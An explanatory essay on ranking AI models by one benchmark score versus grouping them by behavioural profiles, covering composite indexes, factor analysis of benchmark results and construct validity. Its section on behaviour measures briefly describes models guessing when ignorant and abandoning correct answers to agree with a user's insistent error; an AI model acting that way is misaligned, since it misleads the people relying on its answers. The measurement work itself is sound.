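# Ranking AI models by one score or grouping them by many behaviours

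## Scores, profiles and families

Ranking and grouping are two ways to describe how AI models differ. A ranking gives every model one number, such as the percentage of exam questions it answers correctly, and lists the models in order. A grouping puts together models that share many observable features of behaviour, much as a naturalist sorts plants by leaf, flower and fruit. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and then write text in reply to a request (a "prompt").

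Ranking AI models by one score is much more common than grouping them by many behaviours. Developers announce new models with test results, and several provisions of the European Union's AI Act rely on such tests, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). People who argue about whether ranking is a good idea tend to mix up three claims that need different evidence: that models differ along one dimension, that they differ along several, and that they fall into distinct families.

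### From test results to one number

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. Eriksson and colleagues define it as one or more test datasets combined with a metric. The dataset pairs each input with the desired output and is kept separate from the model's training data. The metric is a rule for scoring the model's outputs, usually as a single number. A maths benchmark might use 500 problems with their answers as its dataset and the percentage a model gets right as its metric.

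Results for several models fill a table. *SkillEval* (2026), which presents a method for estimating models' separate skills, writes this score matrix as S, with one row per model and one column per test item, so that Sᵢⱼ is the score of model i on item j. (The columns can just as well be whole benchmarks.) The usual summary is the average of a row:

θᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ

where N is the number of items. *SkillEval* objects that this treats all items as contributing equally to the estimate of a single ability, which is rarely plausible. The objection applies to one reading of the average. Anyone may average a row of numbers; the assumption comes in when somebody takes the result for the amount of some ability that the model has.

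A composite index combines several benchmarks into one score. The term comes from economic statistics. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who rank countries, defines a composite indicator as several indicators compiled into one index "on the basis of an underlying model". A current AI example is the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Other indexes, such as the research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, use a statistical fit instead of fixed weights. The headline score is the number people use to rank models, whether it comes from one benchmark or many.

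A profile reports each measure separately. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) gives both a total score and a profile for the models in an online gallery. On 2 November 2026 Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral, had a total of 26.0 on the Intelligence Index. Its profile was 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. A model with 26 in every category would have the same total but would be a much better choice for scientific work. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) reports eight dimensions separately because an average could hide the weaker safety that comes with strong performance.

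### Capability and conduct

Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and conduct is what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes capability evaluations as covering what systems can and cannot do, with examples ranging from mathematical reasoning to deception. Conduct includes taking risks, flattering the user, and answering when the model doesn't know the answer. "Behavioural sign" here means any observable, repeatable feature of a model's output, whether it reflects capability or conduct.

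The difference matters for ranking because more capability is always better for the task at hand, while a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put this into equations. They start from a standard model of exam results, in which the probability of success on an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the test-taker's capability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Raising θ always raises P. For a tendency (they say "propensity") they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

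P = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)).

θ is now the strength of the tendency, L and U are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the item, and A rescales the result so that it peaks at 1. Success is likely between the limits and unlikely outside them. One of their examples is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the $30 gamble is best. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one goes for the $500.

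Two measures of behaviour will recur. The first is how often a model guesses when it does not know, which is the share of the questions it cannot answer correctly on which it offers an answer anyway instead of admitting ignorance. The second is how often it agrees with a user's error. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) measures this by having the model answer a multiple-choice question, after which the user insists that a different option is right. The rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandons. Counting only those answers avoids confusing ignorance with agreement, though a stronger model will have more hard questions in its count than a weaker one.

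Some headline scores measure conduct as well as capability. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, for example, gives 5% of its weight to not guessing on a test of factual knowledge. Another 5% goes to an office-automation test in which a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a condition it had to preserve.

### Three meanings of "family"

People call models a family when they share a developer, descend from a common ancestor, or behave alike, and models that meet one of these criteria may not meet the others.

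The developer sense is the everyday one: OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini models. It needs no measurement, only a label.

Lineage is descent through shared weights (the numbers a model has learned), shared training data, or distillation, which is training on another model's outputs. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members over five generations. IBM's base model has eighteen direct offspring, of which five are fine-tunes (models given further training) and the rest are quantisations (compressed copies). People outside IBM made many of the later descendants. Some models have several parents, because developers also merge models by averaging their weights. *Can a Crow Hatch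 a Falcon?* (2025) counts 143 models in a family that goes back, through fine-tuning and merging, to one release of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B. As *LLM DNA* (2025) points out, a model can inherit hidden security flaws from another, and it also inherits licence conditions.

Laufer and colleagues also find a "family resemblance" within these trees, but the resemblance is in the licences, languages and tags on the models' web pages. This is not evidence that related models behave alike.

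A model can belong to different families depending on how they are defined. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested a version of Meta's Llama that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its own R1 model. This model belongs with DeepSeek's models if families are defined by developer, with Llama if they are defined by the weights a model started from, and with R1 if they are defined by distillation.

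A behavioural family is a group of models that share many behavioural signs, regardless of maker or ancestry. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of gambles, varying the order, the wording and the kind of explanation they requested, and then correlated the models' choices. Among the leading commercial models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro formed one group, and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 formed another. Correlations were above 0.8 within each group and typically 0.6 or lower across the groups. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google each had models in both groups. Models of the same lineage were also split, with one Qwen 2.5 model in the second group and its mathematical variant in the first. Training for mathematical reasoning seems to separate the two groups. The study used only three basic pairs of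 gambles, so it supports two groups in risky choice but does not show whether the same groups would appear in other behaviour.

Other studies do find that a developer's name is sometimes a fair guide to a model's behaviour, though this can't be assumed in advance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models are more likely to make the same mistake if they share a developer or a base architecture, or if both are accurate. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, compared the responses of 32 models to 10,000 prompts and found that the named model series formed coherent clusters. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found a less consistent pattern among 25 models playing economic games. Anthropic's models were similar to one another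 in the wording of their reasoning, while OpenAI's were more similar to other companies' models than to one another.

### Three rival descriptions

Suppose a score matrix has models as rows and behavioural signs as columns. There are three simple accounts of how its rows differ.

On the one-scale account, each model has a single number θ, and every sign rises or falls steadily with θ, apart from noise. Sorting the models by any sign therefore gives roughly the same order, or its reverse. On the account with several continuous dimensions, each model has a few numbers, which can occur in any combination. On the distinct-groups account, each model belongs to one of a small number of types. Members of a type differ little on the signs that define it, and few models lie between types.

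Two measures that rank the models differently by more than noise are enough to refute the one-scale account. But that result would also be expected if models varied continuously along two dimensions, with no groups. Establishing groups requires showing gaps between the supposed types, meaning regions where models could fall but don't. The presence of gaps is separate from the number of dimensions, since models could form a weak group and a strong group on a single scale.

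Affonso's games show how easily names for types of model can suggest more than the evidence supports. In these repeated games, each player can cooperate with the other or betray ("defect"). Affonso calls a model a "strict reciprocator" if it usually answers cooperation with cooperation and occasionally forgives a defection. A "grudge-holder" also answers cooperation with cooperation but hardly ever forgives. GPT-4.1 cooperated 72.2% of the time after cooperation and 1.5% after defection, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 77.5% and 2.8% of the time. Affonso classes GPT-4.1 as the strict reciprocator and Gemini 3 Pro as the grudge-holder, although Gemini 3 Pro forgave more often. The models' rates do differ, but the line between these two types seems to be drawn for convenience.

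Apparent clusters also need to be checked against a fair baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, with average similarities between 71% and 82%. A reply, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), points out that the original paper compared these figures with the similarity of answers to different prompts, which are bound to be less alike. The reply also reanalysed the main example and did not find the statistical pattern that two tight clusters of answers would produce.

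### Four invented models

An invented example makes the disagreement concrete. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Maths accuracy | Coding accuracy | Guessing when ignorant | Agreeing with a user's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 58 | 52 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 6 | 9 |

Models A and B each have a mean accuracy of 80, and C and D each have 60, so ranking by accuracy ties A with B and C with D.

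Measuring similarity over all four signs gives a different result. One common measure is straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each column. From A to C this is √(20² + 20² + 2² + 2²), or about 28. From A to B it is √(0² + 0² + 55² + 40²), or 68. B is likewise about 28 from D, and C is about 68 from D, so A is grouped with C, and B with D.

The grouping also depends on choices, although it looks more objective than the ranking because nobody chose a headline measure. The calculation gives a percentage point the same weight in every column. Statisticians often divide each column by its standard deviation first, so that widely spread columns do not dominate. After that step, the distances A–B, A–C, B–D and C–D all lie between 2.8 and 2.9, so the four models form a near-perfect square and no longer fall into groups. Adding columns can even change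 which models are paired. With ten more accuracy tests that showed the same 20-point gap, the original calculation would pair A with B.

No single scale fits the table, because A is more accurate than D and guesses more, while B is more accurate than C and guesses less. Two numbers per model, one for accuracy and one for conduct, reproduce every entry to within a point. Sorting the models into two types by conduct also fits, if accuracy can vary freely within each type. A fifth model with entries of 70, 70, 32 and 30 would fit the two-number description but fall between the two types. Four models are too few to show whether such intermediate cases exist.

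Which description is better depends partly on its use. A programmer whose code goes through automatic checks loses little from a wrong guess and can choose by accuracy. Wrong answers matter more on a medical information line. If the rates in the table held there, with maths accuracy standing in for medical knowledge, A would give 12 wrong answers per 100 questions (60% of the 20 it cannot answer) and D between two and three (6% of 40). D could be the safer choice despite its lower score. The OECD handbook takes a similar position in the long-running dispute over whether to combine country indicators into one score. It says a composite is justified by its fitness for the intended purpose and its acceptance by peers.

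Purpose alone is not enough to choose between a score, a profile and a family, because each can fit the data used to build it well. Membership of the A–C group "predicts" a high guessing rate only because the group was formed partly from guessing rates. A fairer test would measure a new behaviour, such as how often each model invents a reference, in models that were not used to build any of the three descriptions, and compare how well the headline score, the profile and the family predict it.

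## The general factor in benchmark scores

The best argument for ranking AI models by one number is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. If a model's maths score roughly predicts its coding, science and general-knowledge scores, then a single number loses little of the information in the separate scores. Researchers have found this pattern in almost every large collection of benchmark results, but they disagree about what causes it and how much of it would remain among models of the same age and size.

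### Correlations, components and factors

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from 1 (they rise together perfectly) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (one falls as the other rises). A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, not their scores. The correlations between all pairs of K benchmarks form a K × K table called the correlation matrix. If every correlation is positive, psychologists call the pattern a "positive manifold".

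Principal component analysis condenses this table. The analyst first standardises each column of the score matrix by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives a value zᵢⱼ for model i on benchmark j. The next step is to find the weights vⱼ, with squares that add up to 1, for which the weighted sum

Gᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ zᵢⱼ

varies as much as possible from model to model. This sum is the first principal component. Its variance is λ₁, the largest "eigenvalue" of the correlation matrix. The second component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The K eigenvalues add up to K, so the first component's share of the variance is λ₁/K.

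If every pair among K benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 + (K − 1)r and all the others are 1 − r. Ten benchmarks that correlate at 0.7 therefore have a first eigenvalue of 7.3, and the first component explains 73% of the variance. But the first component explains 50% even for two uncorrelated benchmarks, because there are only two components. A large share means little unless the reader knows how many benchmarks and models were used. Analysts usually check it with parallel analysis, which computes eigenvalues for random tables of the same shape and keeps only the components whose eigenvalues are larger than their random counterparts.

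Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also calculates an effective dimensionality:

d = (Σₖ λₖ)² / Σₖ λₖ²

The measure d is 1 when a single component accounts for all the variance and K when all K components are equally large. For 19 models on five benchmarks, Krakauer's eigenvalues are 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, which give a d of about 1.2, so the five benchmarks rank the models almost as a single test would.

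Factor analysis is a close relative that starts from a model of where the scores come from. With one factor, the model is

zᵢⱼ = ℓⱼ gᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

Here gᵢ is model i's position on the general factor, ℓⱼ is the loading of benchmark j, and eᵢⱼ is the part of the model's score specific to that benchmark, including noise. If the specific parts are uncorrelated across benchmarks, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. Two coding tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72, and if they correlate at 0.9, they share something besides the general factor. Principal component analysis has no error term. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a benchmark's quirks of wording or format therefore end up in the components.

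### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's index assumes a single dimension from the start. Epoch AI gives each model one capability C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. A logistic curve joins them:

expected score = σ(a(C − D))

This is the S-curve that exam theory uses for a single question, applied to a whole benchmark. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one with 160 should score 73%, and one with 170 should score 88%. A model with 130 should score about 12%. If the questions are multiple choice with four options, the curve starts at 25%, the average score from guessing.

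Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. If several models were tested on both benchmark A and benchmark B and all did much worse on B, then B is harder, and a model tested only on B can be placed on the same scale as a model tested only on A. Chains of overlapping results connect old models to new ones, even though the old benchmarks have become too easy to tell the new models apart. The first version linked about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. The origin and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

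On 11 November 2026 the record ECI score was 174, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, was at 166 in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Small gaps on this scale are uncertain. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes Epoch's new method, which gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. That probability is 99% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1, but only 72% over Claude Opus 5.5.

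A common scale lets researchers measure how fast AI is improving over many years. A single benchmark can't show this if models go from failing it to nearly perfect scores in a year or two. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two years before, and that the change came in April 2024. It would be hard to calculate such a figure from a profile of forty benchmarks when most models have no score on most of them.

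Epoch AI calls the assumption of one number per model "over-simplified". A highly specialised model can score low but be very good at its speciality, and developers can train for particular benchmarks, which raises a model's score more than its ability. Evidence that there is only one dimension has to come from how well the benchmarks agree, not from the index, because the formula would give every model a single number whatever the data looked like.

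### How strongly benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (maths, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Scores on a coding test correlate with scores on a maths test nearly as well as with scores on another coding test, so category labels are a weaker guide to what separates models than one might expect.

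Factor analyses of AI models date back to 2023, when Burnell and colleagues studied only 29 models and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Kearns notes that their factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found one general factor that explained about two-thirds of the variance. They preferred to call it general achievement because they saw little sign that the models could solve unfamiliar problems, an ability psychologists count as part of intelligence. Both studies mostly predate models that reason at length before answering.

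The newer results are similar. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. For Epoch's separate collection of 17 benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.73, the equal-correlation formula also gives a first component that accounts for about 75% of the variance.

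A general factor appears even in creative work. For *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gathered 67 text datasets from published creativity benchmarks and sorted them into six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, storytelling, figurative language, and humour. They averaged each model's results within each domain and ran a factor analysis on the 83 models. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance, with loadings between 0.87 and 0.94. AI judges had scored some of the datasets, so preferences shared by the judges could have produced this pattern, but the datasets scored by formula also gave a single factor. The 81.5% isn't directly comparable with the 75% above, because averaging up to twenty datasets into one domain score removes much of the variation specific to each dataset.

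The creativity factor also differs somewhat from the factor in ordinary benchmarks. Models' creativity scores correlated at 0.55 with a test of reasoning by analogy and at 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. In a separate experiment on five creative tasks, telling models to be creative raised their scores about four times as much as switching on extended reasoning did. Two sets of tests can therefore each have a dominant first factor that ranks models differently, so how general a factor is depends on the tests used to derive it.

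### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after removing the general dimension. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Epoch filled in missing scores with a weighted average from the five most similar models. The first principal component had positive weights, from 0.19 to 0.30, on all the benchmarks that dominated it. It accounted for about half of the variance, well below the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found, perhaps because Epoch's collection is more varied, with video, computer use and games as well as questions and code.

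The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Its largest positive weights were on tests of agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), such as doing office work in a simulated company (0.42) and operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35). Its largest negative weights were on understanding video (−0.35), a visual physics puzzle (−0.28) and the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark (−0.26). The component got its name because the five models that scored highest on it were Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were OpenAI's.

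Parallel analysis alone is weak evidence for Claudiness, and the filled-in scores add some doubt. But the component matches what Anthropic is known to care about, and a similar contrast appears among much newer models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives versions of the Epoch index restricted to one field. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. On the general index at that time, Astra led by 166 to 164. Someone who used the general ranking to choose between the two for writing software would have picked the wrong one. This supports a second dimension, though not a separate Claude type.

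Epoch AI uses Claudiness to contrast two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many abilities that each have to be improved separately. Developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do everything, so the scores still rise together and benchmark tables would look much the same as in the deep world.

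The difference matters for tasks that no developer has trained for. If the common ability is deep, a model with a high score should be good at those too, but in the contingent world there is no reason to expect this. Epoch counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests the contingent world, although such data might still produce broad improvements.

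Epoch suggests testing this by finding an unusual benchmark that models have not seen in training and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted tests from neuropsychology that come fairly close to such a benchmark. They gave ten models three kinds of task: completing abstract patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens without repeating moves, and working out a card-sorting rule that changes without warning. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation would predict. But the correlation was only 0.09 for the pattern puzzles in picture form. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result doesn't refute the deep explanation. It does suggest that vision is a good place to look for abilities that the general factor misses.

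### The same argument about people

In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people, whose scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. He proposed a single underlying variable, g, for "general intelligence". In Krakauer's review of this literature, the first component of human test scores typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, which is less than in most of the AI studies. The g factors from different sets of tests correlate with one another at more than 0.95, and g predicts educational attainment and performance at work. Few people dispute the statistical pattern, but psychologists have long argued about whether g is a real capacity that causes the scores or only a summary of them.

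Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. He proposed that each test draws on a large sample of small mental processes, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose two tests each draw equally on 100 independent processes and have 60 in common. Their scores will correlate at 0.6, apart from noise. A set of such tests would have a strong first factor even though each process is narrow.

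Mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the pattern by suggesting that abilities may begin unrelated and then strengthen one another as a person develops. A child who reads well learns more from a maths textbook, and practising maths problems may improve careful reading. After years of this, people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

All three theories have counterparts for AI. Spearman's g corresponds to Epoch's deep ability. On Thomson's account, benchmark scores would correlate because most benchmarks require some of the same small skills, such as following instructions, doing arithmetic and keeping track of a long text. Mutualism would apply if, for example, practice at writing code made a model better at legal reasoning. The contingent explanation has no close counterpart in humans, because nobody plans a person's abilities the way a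 company plans a product.

Factor analysis can't settle which of these explanations is right, because they all predict positive correlations. Experiments could help settle this more easily for AI models than for people, because a developer can train copies of the same model on different skills and measure what else improves. Until someone does this widely, a large first component is good evidence that one number summarises existing benchmarks well, but weak evidence that models have one ability.

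### Models from different years

AI models have a problem that people sitting a test on the same day do not. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that runs from 2019 to 2025 will show high correlations even between skills that have no connection. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models of any one year but their yearly averages rise in step. If those averages have variance B and the models within a year have variance W, the correlation in the pooled data is

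r = B / (B + W).

If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points between years and 10 points within them, differences between years account for 400/500, or 0.8, of the variance. Epoch AI warns about the effect of such differences on its own correlations. Results for one of its benchmarks run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

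Krakauer examined the problem using 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the scores were available, so each analysis used only the models with complete results. Krakauer ran a separate principal component analysis for each of four periods, using four benchmarks (general knowledge, school maths, competition maths and short programming tasks).

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
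|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest while every developer was improving models the same way, by making them larger, and weakened once some began to train models specially for reasoning. This is plausible, but the last row is weak evidence for it. Standardised scores for four models have at most three nonzero components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were pure noise. Replacing one model could change the figure a lot, and Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

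There is also a statistical reason to expect a smaller share in recent periods. When all the models in a sample are strong and some tests are nearly maxed out, the real differences between models shrink and noise makes up more of the remaining variation. This lowers the correlations without any change in the models' underlying abilities.

Pooling old and new models hides any decline in the first component's share. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release and kept the old ones, the share never fell below 90% and ended at 93%. A better way to account for age is to estimate the upward trend on each benchmark and measure each model's distance above or below it. Krakauer did this for 19 models on five benchmarks, the earlier four plus a set of graduate-level science questions. The first component's share dropped from 90% to 77% and the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71,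 but all ten correlations stayed positive. A model that is unusually good at maths for its release date is usually good for its date on the other benchmarks too. On this evidence, the spread of release dates explains only part of the general factor.

Krakauer also sees specialisation in the correlations that remain after removing the first component. Seven of them are negative, and the overall average is −0.24. Most of this follows from arithmetic, whether or not there is any trade-off between skills. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and five quantities with that constraint and similar variances have an average correlation of −1/4. The pairs that remain positive are more informative. Competition maths correlates with graduate science (0.59), and school maths correlates with short programming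 tasks (0.53), which suggests a modest second dimension that separates difficult reasoning from routine step-by-step work.

### Larger and smaller models

A general factor might also be an indirect measure of model size, since models with more parameters (the learned weights) tend to do better on most tests. Among the 42 open models of known size in the creativity study, Beaty and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between creativity and total parameters. The correlation fell to 0.37 when they counted only the parameters a model uses at any one time.

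Kearns tested this on a much larger sample of 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard, using their scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. The subtasks range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. When Kearns allowed for the effect of size on each subtask, the average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34 out of 19, or from about 62% of the variance to 49%. Size therefore accounts for a good part of the general dimension, but most of it remains.

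Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model", which puts size into the factor analysis. Each model has five abilities, and each ability depends partly on size:

f = w log n + ε

Here n is the number of parameters, w sets how strongly each ability grows with size, and ε is the part of each ability that size doesn't explain. The abilities determine the subtask scores, apart from measurement error. Kearns also transformed the scores so that they follow an S-curve with a floor at the rate of random guessing, as in the Epoch index.

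An ordinary linear factor analysis that ignored model size gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. The structured model gave three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks that need some understanding of meaning, and the third on keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that model size produced the illusion of a dominant factor.

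The thesis's results don't quite support this. When Kearns used the S-curve but left size out, the shares were already 41%, 37% and 14%. Changing the curve's shape split the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate, so there could still be a general factor above them, like g in the standard hierarchy of human abilities.

The measures of fit are mixed as well. Adding size improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which measure fit with a penalty for extra parameters, but slightly worsened the measures of absolute fit. In the S-curve version, the approximation error (RMSEA, where lower is better) rose from 0.062 to 0.068.

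In a second experiment, Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the weakest 80% of models on the missing subtask to learn how those abilities relate to it, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.156, against 1.473 for an established method that uses principal components and 3.561 for model size alone. It beat the principal components method on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the gap in the averages came from a single subtask about sequences of events. The experiment does show that a model's size alone predicts its scores much less accurately than its results on other tasks do.

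The sample of 4,395 models may also be less informative than its size suggests, because many of them are probably variants of the same few base models. Kearns dropped only the models with missing results, while Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 entries on an earlier version of the same leaderboard to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates.

Whether size is a confound depends on the claim. If the aim is to predict which model will do better, it doesn't matter that the better one is larger. If adding parameters improves performance on everything, size could be part of the explanation of a real general ability, and adjusting for size would then remove some of what is being measured. Size is a problem only when the general factor is treated as evidence of an ability that varies among models of the same size. The correlation of 0.48 that remains after adjusting for size supports even that claim.

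### Four abilities instead of one

Researchers who put people on the same scale as AI models in 2026 had to give up the single dimension. Most people find the abstract visual puzzles of a benchmark like ARC-AGI easy and do little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single ranking can reproduce both. The researchers therefore extended the Epoch formula to four abilities θ₁ to θ₄ for each test-taker:

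expected score = c + (1 − c) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

Each benchmark has its own guessing rate c, difficulty b and four weights a₁ to a₄. Because the abilities are added together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The four dimensions were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks carried out by agents, and a mix of older question-answering tests. The best models were above every group of people in science but still below human experts at the puzzles.

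This version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability version did. Some of the gain presumably comes from including people, so it doesn't show that models differ from one another in four ways. Also, only 6% of the cells in the table had scores. Repeated runs of the same analysis produced different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that each new release in a series of models probably improves on the last. The second assumption builds some of the general upward trend back into the results.

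## Whether a score measures the ability it is named after

People name benchmarks and statistical factors after abilities such as reasoning or scientific knowledge, but the name is not evidence that a score depends on that ability. GSM8K, for example, is a widely used set of school maths problems. Its creators recommended it for probing the informal reasoning of language models, but a model also has to read each problem correctly and get the arithmetic right, and it may have seen similar problems in training. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) considers GSM8K a generally valid measure of school maths, and asks for more clarity when people interpret its scores as measuring logical reasoning.

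Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects the construct that people use it to measure. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability or anxiety. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what makes a measurement valid, and three of their answers now appear in debates about AI.

### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wrote for cases in which no single outcome settles what a test measures. They start from the premise that explaining what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. These laws form a "nomological network" that connects constructs with one another and with things people can observe. A construct is acceptable in science only if some of the laws in its network involve observations. A test measures the construct to the extent that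 its scores behave as the network predicts.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Anxiety is the better interpretation if the test also correlates at 0.45 with other students' ratings of their tenseness and at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt their thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. If a prediction fails, the fault could lie in the test or in the theory, and Cronbach and Meehl accept that researchers have some freedom to choose which to revise.

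Samuel Messick proposed a different account in 1989, and Michael Kane later refined it. In their view, validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score, not to the test itself. A conclusion is valid to the extent that evidence supports the assumptions behind it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) lists five kinds of evidence: the content of the questions, the process the test-taker uses to answer them, the pattern among the answers, relations with other measures, and the consequences of using the scores. A high score on short programming exercises might justify using a model for short scripts but not for maintaining a large program. A personality test that works for people needs a new justification when a language model takes it.

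*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and makes mercury expand. The paper therefore recommends that researchers study how the attribute affects the score, not how it relates to other attributes. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by the same three psychologists, argues that a statistical model of differences between people supports causal claims about those differences only. Likewise, a comparison of fifty AI models might show that differences in ability cause differences in scores, without revealing how any one model produces its answers.

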